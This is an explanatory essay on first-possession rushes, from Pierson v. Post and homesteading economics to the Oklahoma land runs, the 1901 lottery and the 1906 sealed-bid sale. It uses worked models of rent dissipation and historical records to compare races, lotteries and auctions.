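# First-possession rushes for new resources, from land runs to orbital slots

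## What a first-possession rush is

In the United States, the Homestead Act of 1862 let a family claim 160 acres of public land west of the Mississippi and Missouri if it paid about ten dollars and occupied the land continuously for five years. The government announced in advance which blocks it would open, and crowds of settlers raced for the tracts, most famously in the Oklahoma run of 1889. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, estimates that about 250 million acres passed to claimants under the act.

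These races followed from the rule of first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes it in the way the law or custom recognizes. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, the legal scholar Haddock writes that priority of possession establishes priority of title. A rush is a burst of competing claims on a newly opened resource under a rule that rewards being early. The claimants want rent, which in economics means whatever a resource yields beyond the cost of claiming and using it. If a field grows $12 of wheat a year, and seed, labour and defending the claim cost $10, the rent is $2. The first taker doesn't have to pay anyone for that rent, so people race to claim it, and the money and effort they spend on speed can use up much of it. Economists call this rent dissipation.

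First possession leads to a rush only when many people learn of the same prize at about the same time and have a similar chance of reaching it. People take parking places and restaurant seats by first possession every day, mostly in good order. People can't race for a lost coin if nobody knows where it is.

### What counts as taking possession

The definition above depends on the words "in the way the law or custom recognizes", and the standard case on the point is Pierson v. Post, which New York's Supreme Court decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting with hounds on uninhabited ground in the state and was close to catching a fox when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed it and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, and Pierson took the case to the Supreme Court. Both sides agreed that a wild fox has no owner and that a person comes to own one only by "occupancy",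 an older legal term for taking possession, but they disagreed about which act counts as occupancy. CALI's *Acquisition by Possession* reprints their arguments. Pierson's lawyer insisted on an actual taking. Post's lawyer answered that pursuit is all the possession a fleeing animal allows, so it should count for as long as it lasts.

The court sided with Pierson. Judge Tompkins held that a hunter who had mortally wounded the fox and kept after it, or who had trapped it in a net, would have owned it, because it could no longer escape. Merely chasing it gave no right. He reasoned that if seeing, starting or following an animal were enough, the courts would face endless disputes over who had done so first. Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that no one would keep a pack of hounds if a stranger could step in at nightfall and take the fox. He would have given it to any pursuer with a reasonable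 prospect of catching it. Both opinions, which appear in Open Casebook's *Allocation*, rest on predictions about hunters' behavior for which the judges had no evidence.

The disagreement matters for every rush because the definition of possession determines when the race ends. Under Livingston's rule it ends early, once one hunter is clearly ahead, and the others can stop. Under Tompkins's rule everyone keeps going until someone captures the animal, but there is then little doubt about who captured it.

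Custom can also determine which act establishes ownership. Whalers at Provincetown, Massachusetts, shot fin-back whales with explosive lances that carried each crew's mark. The dead whale sank and rose one to three days later, sometimes far away. In Ghen v. Rich (1881), a man had found such a whale on a beach 17 miles from the kill and sold it at auction. The federal court awarded its value, $71.05 in all, to the whaler who had shot it. The judge reasoned that killing and marking the whale was the only way the whaler could take possession of it, and that no one would stay in the trade if a chance finder could keep the catch.

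The qualifying act takes four main forms. The simplest is arriving, as the settlers did. The second is working the resource. Leonard and Libecap's *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* explains that in 18 western US states, users gained rights to river water by being first to find it and put it to beneficial use. The third is filing a claim in a register, which is how people acquire internet domain names. The fourth is building. In Brumagin v. Bradshaw (1870), a dispute over land in San Francisco, the court left it to a jury to consider whether George Treat's fence across the neck of a peninsula had given the public enough notice that he had taken the land behind it. Many systems combine these acts. A homesteader, for example, had to reach the land, file a claim to it and then live there.

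Filing is usually cheap, which encourages abuse through paper claims. A paper claim is filed to hold a place by someone with little or no present means of using the resource. The holder may hope to use the resource later, to sell it, or only to keep a rival out. The usual remedy is a diligence requirement, under which a claim lapses unless its holder works, builds or launches by a deadline. The five years of occupation under the Homestead Act served this purpose, as did the assessment work that the General Mining Law of 1872 required of miners on public land before they could apply for full title.

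Ordinary property law requires much less of an owner. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) describes an 1871 Connecticut case in which a farmer raked manure from a public roadside into heaps and left it overnight while he went home for a cart. Another man began to haul it away, but the court held that the heaps still belonged to the farmer, who did not have to guard them. For minerals, water and trademarks, however, the law has developed stricter "use it or lose it" rules. Their drawback is that a holder may do work that has no purpose except to keep the claim.

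### Stocks and flows

First-possession claims also differ in how much the first taker gets. *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes claims on the entire stock of a resource from claims on a single flow out of it. Whoever claims a stock owns the source and everything it will yield, such as a plot of land with its future harvests or a radio frequency with its future broadcasts. A claim on a flow covers only what the claimant has already taken, such as the fish in the hold or the barrel of oil at the surface. The remaining fish and the oil still underground belong to no one until someone takes them. Lawyers call this second arrangement the rule of capture.

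Which of the two applies depends largely on how hard it is to keep others out. Nobody on the American plains could guard a living herd of bison, so hunters owned only the animals they killed. The law can also change which one applies. Under one doctrine of groundwater, a landowner owns whatever he pumps, but his neighbour may pump from the same source tomorrow. Under another, the first successful user gets a permanent right to a measured quantity each year. Both kinds of right can also exist on the same land. A town may divide its surface into small private plots whose owners compete to drain the same oil reservoir underneath.

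People race to claim a stock once, before anyone owns it, and Lueck and Miceli point out that this race leaves the resource itself unaltered. The race to claim a flow starts again every day and can deplete the resource.

### How a resource opens, and for whom

A resource can open to claims because people become able to reach it. Sunken ships could not be salvaged for centuries, until remote vehicles could find them. In 1992 a US court accepted live pictures from remote cameras as possession of a wreck's treasure, though no one had touched it. A resource can also open because taking it becomes legal. French farmers already had game within reach when the feudal monopoly on hunting collapsed at the start of the Revolution. Farmers everywhere then began to shoot it, mainly to protect their crops, until the state had to impose strict limits.

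The remaining way is a rise in value. A claimant has to mark, defend and register what he takes, and nobody bothers while the thing is worth less than that effort. In a well-known example from 1967, the economist Harold Demsetz described the Montagnais of Quebec, among whom anyone could hunt beaver until European traders began to buy the furs. Families then came to hold rights to particular beaver populations. The example shows rising value leading people to establish rights, but it is not by itself evidence that they raced for them.

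Bouckaert calls the land of the American West unowned under the US legal system, but not necessarily under the systems of the tribes who lived there. The legal scholar Joseph Singer goes further. He argues that title to almost every parcel in the United States goes back to a forced taking from first possessors, which is the reverse of respect for first possession. The settlers who lined up for a tract were first only among the people the government allowed to compete.

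Australian law had a doctrine for this, terra nullius, or land belonging to no one. Colonial powers extended it to inhabited land, partly on the ground that the inhabitants did not cultivate the soil. Queensland annexed the Murray Islands in 1879 and more than a century later still argued that the annexation had made the Crown absolute owner of the land, although the Meriam people had lived there throughout. In Mabo v. Queensland (No. 2) in 1992, six of the seven judges of Australia's High Court rejected that argument and recognized the islanders' native title, but under the ruling the government could still extinguish that title by law.

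Newcomers could also set aside the local definition of possession. In 1862 the House of Lords heard a dispute over a whale that an Inuit harpooner, working for an English ship, had struck in a traditional Inuit fishing ground. By Inuit custom, the whale belonged to the first person whose harpoon stayed in it with a sealskin float attached. The Lords instead applied the English whalers' rule, which lets the next ship take a whale that gets free of the line, and the harpooner's side lost.

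### Other ways to choose the first holder

First possession has several rivals, and each takes the advantage out of mere speed:

- A lottery draws the holder at random from those who apply.
- An auction gives the resource to the highest bidder.
- Under administrative choice, an agency picks the holder on criteria that it or the legislature has set.
- Under common ownership a group holds the resource jointly and keeps outsiders out, as English villagers did with their pastures.

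Each of these alternatives takes money or effort. An auctioneer has to describe the lot, secure it against trespassers and find bidders. Sometimes an auction is impossible, because nobody can auction an invention before someone has made it. All the alternatives except common ownership also need an authority able to run them, and for much of the history of the common law no such authority existed. This partly explains why first possession is so widespread, whatever its merits.

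The methods also overlap more than the list suggests. Governments that introduced tradable fishing quotas commonly allocated them by each boat's past catch, and the US sulphur dioxide program gave firms permits based on their past emissions. Lueck and Miceli regard this as first possession carried out by an agency, and the description fits because the quota goes to whoever was fishing first, though some economists call it a giveaway.

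### Why it matters who comes first

If the winner of a race may sell the resource, it might seem to matter little who wins. The economist Ronald Coase made the argument behind this idea in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He imagined a cattle-raiser and a crop farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them, where adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser must pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 on top of its keep. If he owes nothing, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to stop at two steers, so he forgoes $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he will keep it only if the extra meat is worth more than all his extra costs, including the $3. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, though the rule determines who pays whom.

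Applied to a rush, the argument implies that a plot or a frequency will end up with whoever can get the most value from it, because that person either won the race or bought from the winner. The application is plausible because Coase developed the idea while studying how the US government assigned broadcasting frequencies.

Economists later named the result the Coase theorem and stated it in dozens of ways, some inconsistent with one another. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, offers a version that he considers logically valid and that is more guarded than the popular one. If people are rational and transacting costs nothing, the resource will go to an efficient use no matter who first holds the right. It will go to the *same* use in every case only if further conditions hold, roughly that a person's wealth does not affect what they would offer or accept. Winning a large tract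 of land makes a poor family much richer, so that condition may well fail in a rush.

Coase regarded costless trading as an unrealistic simplification. About two thirds of his article deals with a world where bargaining is expensive, and there the first assignment can persist. Buyers have to find the holder, agree on exactly what is for sale and trust that a court will uphold the deal. This is harder when there are many holders. Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck found that splitting ownership of single tracts among many people had sharply reduced the value of what farmland on American Indian reservations produced. Even where resale is easy, the first assignment determines who grows rich from the resource, and later sales don't refund what the losers spent on the race.

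The evidence on the size of these effects varies in strength. Economic models can show when a race should waste value, but not how much was wasted in a given place. Historical records supply amounts, and natural experiments, in which similar people or places happened to fall under different rules, come closest to isolating the effect of a rule. A register of live claims counts what people have filed for, which may be far from what they use. Legal texts establish what claimants may do, site surveys establish how much there is to claim, and records of reversals show how much it cost to take back early claims. The accuracy of projections about resources that no one can reach yet depends on their assumptions.

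## Theory: when racing destroys the value of what is claimed

A farmer who moves to the frontier gives up a harvest at home. If he moves while the frontier plot is still poor, he gives up more than he gains. He would do better to wait, but under first possession someone else may take the plot before he does.

Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, studied this problem in research and development, and Haddock applied the analysis to land. In his example, a farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On a vacant western plot they would earn 200 in year t, and that figure rises by 10 a year. The best plan is to stay in the East until year t and then move. But at a 10 percent interest rate, the extra earnings after year t are worth 1,100 as of that year, so a farmer would accept a loss of 10 by moving a year early to secure them. Another farmer would move two years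 early and lose 30, and others would go earlier still. The earliest move comes ten years before t, when the plot earns only 100. A settler who moves then loses as much before year t, with interest, as he gains afterwards, so he is no better off than if he had stayed in the East.

### The best date and the race date

Lueck and Miceli set out a general version. Taking possession costs a single sum, C. From then on the owner gets a yearly yield, after running costs, that would be R today and grows at the rate g, so it reaches R·e^(gt) in year t. The interest rate, r, is higher than g. In today's money, a claim made in year T is worth

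V(T) = R·e^(−(r−g)T) / (r−g) − C·e^(−rT)

The first term is the value of all the yields from year T onward, and the second is the cost of the claim.

A person with no rivals chooses the year that makes V largest. Each year he waits, he loses that year's yield but saves a year's interest on C. The interest is larger at first, so he should wait until the two are equal, when R·e^(gT) = rC.

Now suppose many people could claim the same land at the same cost. As long as V is above zero, each of them will try to claim just before the others, so the date moves earlier until V is zero, which happens when R·e^(gT) = (r−g)C. If the land is growing in value, r − g is smaller than r, so the race date comes before the best date.

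Suppose land would yield 1 a year today, the yield grows 3 percent a year, claiming the land costs 100, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The best time to claim is year 54, when the yield reaches 5, and the claim's present value is then 10.3 net of its cost. Racers claim in year 23, when the yield reaches 2, and the net value is zero. The winner ends up with valuable land, but the 100 he spent could have earned 5 a year elsewhere, and the land yields less than that for three decades, so his early losses cancel out his later gains.

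Nobody else gains what the racers lose. Haddock contrasts this with a firm entering a monopolized industry, which hurts the existing firm but lowers prices, so buyers gain more than the firm loses. By contrast, an extra racer only makes the others spend more or start sooner. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, criticized homesteading for causing such wasteful races.

### A cheaper claimant and a faster-growing prize

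Racing destroys all of the value only when the racers are alike. Suppose one settler can claim for 100, but the rival with the next-lowest cost would have to pay 150. The rival breaks even when the yield reaches 3, shortly before year 37. The lower-cost settler can wait until just before that date to claim, and he keeps about 8.0 of the possible 10.3. If the rival's cost were 250 or more, the rival would not break even before year 54, so the lower-cost settler could wait for the best date and keep everything.

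In general, he can safely wait if his rival's cost is at least r/(r−g) times his own. That ratio is 2.5 here, but it rises with the growth rate. At 4 percent growth it is 5, so a given cost advantage protects less of the rent. The table shows both cases, with the winner's cost at 100.

| Growth | Cheapest rival's cost | Winner claims in | Value in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | no rival | year 54 | 10.3 |
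| 3% | 100 | year 23 | 0 |
| 3% | 150 | just before year 37 | 8.0 |
| 4% | no rival | year 40 | 53.5 |
| 4% | 100 | year 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 150 | year 10 | 30.1 |

One extra percentage point of growth makes the land five times as valuable to someone who can wait, but identical racers still end up with nothing. They claim it in year 0, forty years too early. Against a rival whose cost is 150, the settler with the lower cost keeps 56 percent of the possible value, compared with 78 percent at the slower growth rate.

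As g approaches r, the yield that triggers a race, (r−g)C, shrinks toward zero. People would then race for land that yields almost nothing, because they value its distant yields so highly. The best date moves much less, and even at g = r it would be year 32. Once g reaches r, the land's future yields are worth an infinite amount in today's money and the formula no longer works. Haddock remarks that someone would already have occupied such land. The trigger depends on the gap between the two rates, so a boom that raised interest rates along with growth, as an AI boom might, would not necessarily start races sooner.

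### When everyone has to start on the same day

Racers can't claim a resource before it opens. At 4.5 percent growth, identical racers in the example would have wanted to claim the land 15 years ago. If the government opens it only today, a claim is worth a net 100 on the first morning, because the future yields are worth 200 and the claim costs 100. People then compete for that 100 by other means, such as faster horses or better scouting.

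In a simple model, each racer's chance of winning a resource worth 100 equals his share of everyone's spending. If he spends x and the others spend Y between them, his expected gain is 100·x/(x+Y) − x. Spending a little more raises that gain as long as 100·Y/(x+Y)² is greater than 1. With five equal racers, Y is 4x, and each stops at x = 16. Together they spend 80. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so his expected gain is 20 − 16 = 4.

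With n equal racers, total spending is (n−1)/n of the prize, so two racers use up half of it and ten use up 90 percent. Lueck and Miceli derive the same pattern for a pasture open to everyone, where each herder's share of the output matches his share of the effort. The pasture's whole value disappears only as the number of herders grows without limit.

In the example, the contest adds to the loss from claiming too soon. A sole claimant who waited until year 36 would have held land worth about 150 in today's money. Claiming on opening day reduces that to 100, and the contest reduces it further to 20.

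These figures depend on how closely spending determines success. If the biggest spender always won, even two equal racers would on average spend the full 100 between them. If spending only shifts the odds, as assumed above, differences between racers again save part of the prize. If one of two racers has to pay twice as much for the same speed, their total spending falls from 50 to about 44, and the racer with lower costs wins two times out of three.

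### Who keeps a rent

Settlers can also compete for the advantages themselves. If a rival can buy or copy the lower-cost settler's methods, the two settlers' costs become equal and the race again uses up all the value. Lueck and Miceli consider that extreme unlikely, because some advantages come from talent or luck that spending cannot offset.

They also cite models in which everyone knows everyone else's abilities. Only the strongest competitor enters, since the others can see that they would lose, and he can then take his time. This result seems to depend on rivals having to spend heavily before they can claim anything. In the land example, a rival can arrive in year 37 and pay 150, so he has no reason to stay away even if he knows that the other settler's costs are lower. The settler with lower costs therefore still has to go early.

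In some markets, a late entrant can earn more than the first. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini model two firms developing a new product, one of which enters early with a low-quality version while the other keeps working and later sells a better one. The later firm earns more, and no monopoly rent is lost. This possibility matters for inventions but not for land, because a second settler cannot claim an improved version of the same plot.

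Leonard and Libecap (2015), in *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, argue more broadly that some users keep rents even where access is open. Early models predicted that all rents would be lost because they assumed identical users. In practice, people with lower costs look for the most productive places, build up skill and equipment there, and earn more than the last person to enter, who barely breaks even. They then protect these earnings by forming local property rules, specializing, or keeping what they know to themselves.

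Leonard and Libecap's article draws on oil, gas and fisheries, where people compete for flows, so it doesn't directly measure the loss in a one-time race for a stock. But it helps explain why wasteful arrangements last. Users who earn little under open access want formal rights, while those who have done well resist them. If reform produced a large enough gain, the first group should be able to pay the second to agree, but Leonard and Libecap argue that the first group is often unwilling to pay the minimum the second would accept.

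For western water claims, Leonard and Libecap see no basis for rent dissipation even in a rush, provided that searching reveals lasting features of each site and other people recognize each claim. In *Three Essays on the Structure of Property Rights to Natural Resources*, Leonard (2016) reports that early claimants' searches also lowered costs for those who followed, which gave people some reason to wait, although the best sites were running out.

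### When the law should end the race

In the example, most of the rent survives when the claimants' costs are 100 and 150, but none survives when their costs are equal. If such differences preserve value, the law can save some of it by granting title when claimants differ most. Lueck predicts that the law will tend to do this where first possession could set off a race.

That moment usually comes early. Lueck and Miceli expect any lead to shrink over time as others learn to copy the leader. The discoverer of a vein of ore has a large advantage while nobody else knows where it is, but very little once the news spreads. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch, who compared patents to mining claims, similarly argued for granting a patent once an inventor has roughly marked out a new idea. This stops others from spending money to win the same right and lets the holder organize the remaining work.

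According to Lueck and Miceli, the law tends to accept cheap acts of possession made before a costly race begins, and then lets the owner sell freely. A cheap act helps because it separates the claim from the main investment. A settler who can secure land by marking its boundary in year 23 can wait until year 54 to build the farm. A diligence requirement limits the holder's freedom to wait and may force work to start too soon, which is the loss that Barzel and Haddock describe.

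The support for Lueck's prediction comes from legal rules across many fields, and it is hard to tell from the rules alone how much claimants differed when the law gave them title. Scholars also disagree about how much past races wasted. Lueck and Miceli cite some studies that criticize homesteading and water claims as wasteful, and others that find little waste in patents, mining and broadcasting. They also cite the economist Douglas Allen, who finds little waste in homesteading.

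### Is clarity worth the cost?

In *Past and Future*, the law professor Epstein defends first possession even if the race wastes resources. He argues that time is the best single measure for settling who owns what, because it can rank any number of claims and, except in a rare tie, produces one winner. A rule that weighed several factors would force judges to compare things that have no common scale. If the law gave land to the first person to make "substantial use" of it, for example, people would go to court over what counts as substantial, and nobody could safely invest in the meantime. Epstein admits that his rule encourages people to claim too early but considers this "tolerable in light of the alternatives". He argues that state grants would only move the expense from the open field to the legislature.

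Giving a resource to whoever arrives first doesn't settle how much of it he gets. At a 1985 round table, which Merrill edited as *Time, Property Rights, and the Common Law*, Jack Carr asked whether the first person to land in North America would own the whole continent. Epstein answered that claimants had usually staked the edges of what they took, which showed others where the claim ended. Having to mark a boundary as well as arrive first brings back some of the expense.

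Haddock replies that any rule based on a single measure produces one owner. A rule giving land to the strongest would too, and he thinks that rule explains more of history. First possession also depends on force, because a claimant needs an authority willing to keep others out. In Haddock's model, the cost described as tolerable equals the entire benefit of bringing the new land into use.

He prefers that the government take title first and auction it. Bidders would pay up to the full value of waiting for the best date, and the winner would have no reason to start sooner. An auction also makes better use of private knowledge. Someone who knows that a plot is unusually good can outbid the rest and develop it at the right time. Under first possession, that person has to move before less informed people find the plot worth claiming, and may move even earlier because they can't be sure when that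 will be.

The land example gives a rough test of this proposal. An auction would preserve 10.3 in today's money, so it is worthwhile only if the government's extra costs are lower than that. These include the costs of guarding the land and running the sale. Lueck and Miceli also cite Epstein's warning that interest groups would try to bend the auction rules in their own favour. Haddock's case is therefore strongest where a capable government can identify and guard the resource in advance, and Epstein's is stronger where it can't.

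Even a capable government may find it hard to make people wait. Bell (2024), in *Title in the Shadow of Possession*, argues that the law sometimes has to recognize control that people already exercise, because a property system that ignored it would become irrelevant. If settlers expect this, the promise of a future auction won't keep them off the land. Haddock himself notes that squatters on US public land sometimes later obtained title through politics. He also notes that the power to take title and sell it is valuable, so governments may race one another for it.

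Haddock's argument has an exception for things that nobody has yet discovered. If a fifteenth-century king had announced that he would auction any new land after its discovery, few of his subjects would have gone looking. For inventions, Haddock accepts first possession with a time limit, as in patents, because a shorter right is a smaller prize and gives people less reason to hurry. In the numerical example, a title lasting about 25.5 years would move the racers' break-even date to year 54, the best date. The claimant would only recover his costs, and later users would get the rest of the value. This works better for an idea, which everyone can use once the patent ends, than for land, which would need a new owner and might set off another race. Setting the right length also requires knowing the costs and values, which differ from one invention to the next.

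Haddock would not cancel titles that people won in wasteful races. The money they spent is gone either way, and owners who fear losing their land will invest less in it.

### What a total loss requires

The conclusion that a race destroys the whole rent rests on three main assumptions: that the racers are identical, that they know what the resource will yield, and that the winner's title is secure. When the racers differ, the loss is generally smaller, as the lower-cost settler's 8.0 shows.

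Uncertainty about value can either reduce or increase the waste from racing. A person who alone knows that a resource is valuable may claim it cheaply, before others become interested. But if people are guessing, the most optimistic will tend to claim first. Suppose a settler expects 4 percent growth when the true rate is 3 percent. He pays 100 to claim the land in year 0, when its yields are really worth only 50. The race has then destroyed more value than the land could have earned under the best plan.

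Insecure title makes the prize less valuable and so delays the race. If the winner faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing the land without compensation, racers in the example break even in year 37, which is closer to the best date than year 23, when they break even with secure title. The delay doesn't necessarily reduce the total waste, however, because an owner who could lose the land has reason to spend money on guards and lawsuits, and those who want to take it will spend money too.

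## Land runs and homesteading: records and natural experiments

In the last section's examples, settlers paid for land in one sum on the day they claimed it. The Homestead Act instead required mainly that American homesteaders live on the land for five years, and many left before then.

### From claim to title

Heads of families and single people over 21 could apply if they were citizens or intended to become citizens and had never taken up arms against the United States. Single, widowed, divorced and deserted women qualified.

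Bradsher, in *How the West Was Settled*, describes how a settler claimed a homestead. The applicant chose up to 160 acres of surveyed public land and paid a ten-dollar filing fee, plus a small sum to the land office's representative. He then had six months to move in. Over the next five years he had to build a dwelling and cultivate part of the land, and he could not be away for more than six months in any year. The law set no minimum area for cultivation, but he had to cultivate enough to show good faith. At the end he published notice that he intended to complete the claim, paid another six dollars and received a patent, the government's deed to the land.

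A settler who didn't want to wait could "commute" the claim by living there for six months and then buying the land for $1.25 an acre. Speculators hired people to spend six months on good plots and then bought the land at that price, often far below its worth. Some claimants wheeled a cabin from one plot to the next and paid witnesses to swear that they had seen a dwelling on each. Land officers could not easily check compliance with the residence rule across thousands of square miles.

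Historians disagree about how many claimants succeeded. In *Homesteading by the Numbers*, Arrington (2007) gives about 4 million claims and 270 million acres, or a tenth of the country's land, between 1863 and 1986. He says that more than half of homesteaders "proved up", meaning they met the conditions and got title. Bradsher estimates that perhaps 2 million people filed the 4 million claims and that about 800,000 of them, or 40 percent, received at least one patent. The mapping project in Bunk's *Land Acquisition and Dispossession* shows 2.3 million claims and 900,000 patents, or 39 percent, from 1863 to 1912, although people who filed shortly before 1912 had not yet had time to finish.

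Commutation may explain part of the gap, because a commuted claim ended in a purchase. More than a fifth of homesteaders commuted their claims between 1881 and 1904. But many people gave up, at least a million in the nineteenth century by Bradsher's count. Any estimate of the resources homesteading used has to include the years they spent on land they never owned.

Those who stayed often had poor land. By 1871 Congress had granted railroads some 181 million acres, largely in alternate sections along their tracks, and homesteaders often had to settle 30 to 60 miles from a line. People with cash could also buy public land outright, and Bradsher estimates that speculators bought about 100 million acres between 1862 and 1900. The homestead patents he reports for 1871 to 1900 would cover about 77 million acres at 160 acres each. Homesteaders were often racing for land that the railroads and buyers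 had left, which reduced the rent they could gain.

### The run of 1889

The land opened in 1889 was an exception, because the government reserved it for homesteaders and much of it was good. It covered nearly 3,000 square miles in the middle of Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. The Creek and Seminole nations had conditionally ceded it to the United States in 1866. Ranchers grazed cattle there almost without restriction, and settlers known as boomers repeatedly tried to move in.

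In 1885 Congress authorized the Indian Office to end the remaining Native claims. Its agents did nothing for three years because they expected any settlement to doom the whole reservation system. According to *History of Public Land Law Development*, the government persuaded the two nations to give up the land after heavy pressure from railroads, other businesses and would-be settlers. Bradsher writes that the government forced them to give it up. The nations received nearly $4.2 million.

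Two acts of Congress in March 1889 made the district public land and limited each claimant to 160 acres. According to the National Cowboy Museum, a clause in one of them, the Springer Amendment, also denied squatters' rights to people who had already settled there. Anyone who entered and occupied the land before the opening would lose the right to claim any of it. On March 23 President Benjamin Harrison set the opening for noon on April 22.

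The rule therefore punished ordinary first possession by barring the first people on the land from owning it. Alston, Harris and Mueller (2009), in *De Facto and De Jure Property Rights*, argue that land conflict is smallest when a government gives title to those already in possession. In Oklahoma the government denied title to early occupants and then had to keep people out until noon.

Crowds gathered on the borders, and at noon they rode, drove and ran in. According to Bradsher, they had claimed every available homestead by sunset, more than 1.9 million acres in all. *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush* gives a count of more than 11,000 farms claimed, which is roughly consistent with that acreage. Thousands more people wanted town lots. Guthrie, a small railroad station that morning, had between 10,000 and 15,000 people in tents by nightfall.

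Nobody counted the people at the starting line. Bradsher gives 100,000, while *History of Public Land Law Development* cites an estimate of 50,000. The run looks more wasteful at the higher figure, because if 100,000 people had raced for 11,000 farms, eight in nine would have gone home with nothing.

Both figures are probably too high for the farms. A census in 1890 found 54,234 people in the whole district, including townspeople and children, although some who had failed to get land had no doubt left by then. Reporters worked mainly from railroad towns such as Guthrie, where the crowds were thickest. Some later openings drew much less interest than their reputation suggests. Bradsher writes that 30,000 waiting homesteaders quickly settled the Cheyenne and Arapaho reservation in April 1892, but by another account about four fifths of the land on offer was still unclaimed at the end of the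 first day.

Crowd size is a poor measure of waste. Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, instead studied the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from five runs and one lottery. In their model, people compete through speed because the price of land is fixed near zero. They should therefore race faster for better land and where racing is cheaper. The claims matched both predictions. They conclude that spending on speed used up potential rents.

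The result supports the theory's prediction about what makes people hurry, but it doesn't show what share of the land's value they lost. Good plots would also tend to go first if everyone travelled at the same pace and the earliest arrivals took the best land.

### The people who were there before noon

The ban on early entry applied to anyone who should "enter upon and occupy" the land, but the meaning of that phrase was unclear. Chapman (1957), in *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma*, points out that Congress could have disqualified everyone who was inside the district before the opening, but chose looser wording. Railroad employees, traders and Indian agents lived there lawfully, and the government sent in deputy marshals to keep order. Many people in these groups wanted land too.

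Two federal inspectors reported that about 300 people were in and around Guthrie before noon, including land officials and men who had stowed away on freight trains. One inspector saw men finish a survey of the town before 11 a.m. At Kingfisher, the site of the second land office, a newspaper reporter had found 500 people the day before. Some people who later claimed farms had entered with a pass to haul lumber for the land offices. The first claimant at Guthrie to swear in an affidavit that he had not come early swore falsely. He reportedly had help from a deputy marshal and the official in charge of the land register.

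People called those who used a job or permit to enter the land early "legal sooners". Those with no such excuse were first called "moonshiners", presumably because they came in by moonlight, and later "sooners". The noon start was also open to dispute, because railroad time at Guthrie reached twelve about half an hour before the sun was at its highest.

Officials made the confusion worse. Ten days before the run, the head of the General Land Office wrote that he was inclined to excuse people who had been in the district with permission when the law passed. His superior, the Secretary of the Interior, opposed any law that would ratify what the sooners had done.

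By 1892 the land office had recorded about 5,000 contested claims, and some cases reached the Supreme Court. That is a large number compared with 11,000 farms, although it may include town lots and land from later openings. *Order and Disorder (1993)* reports that contemporaries claimed as many as half of the successful claimants in 1889 were sooners. But accusers could benefit from making a complaint. Moses Standley, for example, won a case against one of the lumber haulers. A person who had lost the race could still hope to get a plot by proving that its holder had started early, so the number of complaints is an unreliable guide to the number of offenders.

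These disputes count against Epstein's view that time is a simple way to rank claims. In Oklahoma, the ranking depended on where each claimant had been at noon, and the people best placed to testify were often his rivals. The courts took years to decide who had come first.

The largest run followed on September 16, 1893, in the Cherokee Outlet, a strip of 6.5 million acres to the north. Bradsher estimates that 100,000 to 150,000 people took part, though this figure warrants the same caution as the earlier ones. The strip could have held at most about 40,000 farms of 160 acres each. Soldiers burned the grass beforehand to drive out early entrants and expose the survey markers, but sooners still got in. Ash blew over the people waiting to register, and the burning left many of the winners without pasture for their animals.

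### A lottery in 1901 and sealed bids in 1906

According to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *Opening Western Oklahoma*, the runs put strangers under great stress and set them against one another, and their quarrels led to violence or to lawsuits lasting months or years. It also notes that officials used lotteries and a sealed-bid auction for the later openings. Cook (2018), in *Oklahoma's Land Lottery*, describes the 1901 lottery as an attempt to avoid the earlier scrambles and lawlessness.

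The lottery covered about 13,000 plots on land of the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita peoples. Under the allotment policy of the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into individual farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family and 40 acres for a child, and opened the "surplus" land to settlers. The act required tribes to consent to the sale of this land, but *History of Public Land Law Development* remarks that "the West had ways of convincing Indians" to agree.

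President McKinley's proclamation of the 1901 opening states that the Wichita and affiliated bands had given up their land "forever and absolutely". The Kiowa challenged the opening in court. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court reaffirmed Congress's power to allot reservation land, as RallyPoint's *Kiowa-Comanche-Apache Opening* recounts. Changing from a run to a lottery made the process more orderly for settlers but did not help the people losing the land.

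The lottery rules printed in The El Reno News (1901) required applicants to register in person. Honorably discharged soldiers and sailors could register through an agent, but each agent could represent only one of them. Each applicant received a non-transferable certificate that allowed him to go and examine the land. The draw then determined who could choose a plot, so having a fast horse or hiding on the land the night before no longer gave anyone an advantage.

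A lottery can still be wasteful if many people pay to enter. Suppose a plot is worth $1,000 and registering costs each person $50 in fares and lost wages. People will keep coming until there are 20 applicants per plot, when each person's chance is worth only $50. Together, those 20 will have spent the plot's whole value. Requiring people to appear in person made it harder for one man to enter many times, but raised the cost for everyone. Some people camped near the land for more than a year before it opened.

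In 1906 Congress ordered the sale of 480,000 acres of grazing land that it had left to the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache for common use, together with 25,000 acres of woodland. Allotments for children born since June 1900 came first, and some existing tenants could buy the tracts they leased. The Interior Department chose to sell the land by sealed bid. That December it received 7,621 envelopes containing nearly a quarter of a million bids. It sold 380,791 acres for $4,015,785, an average of $10.54 an acre, or $1,686 for a standard 160-acre plot.

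Homesteaders elsewhere paid about sixteen dollars in fees for the same acreage. The difference roughly indicates how much value a run or lottery could leave for people to compete over. It isn't an estimate for the farms of 1889, which were on different land that was opened before the region had many towns.

The methods also differed in how people could cheat and in who was likely to win:

- In the run, the main fraud was early entry. People who lived nearby, had good horses or held a government job had the best chance.
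- The main danger in the lottery was that someone would register repeatedly or use stand-ins. Any eligible person who could afford the trip had the same chance, including people with no skill at farming.
- An auction gives bidders a reason to collude or bid through others. It favours people with money or credit, but a losing bidder keeps what he offered.

In the 1906 sale, a rule meant to spread ownership kept some land from being sold. The department limited how much land each bidder could win, and 8,198 acres, only about 2 percent of the land on offer, went unsold because everyone who bid for them had already won other tracts.

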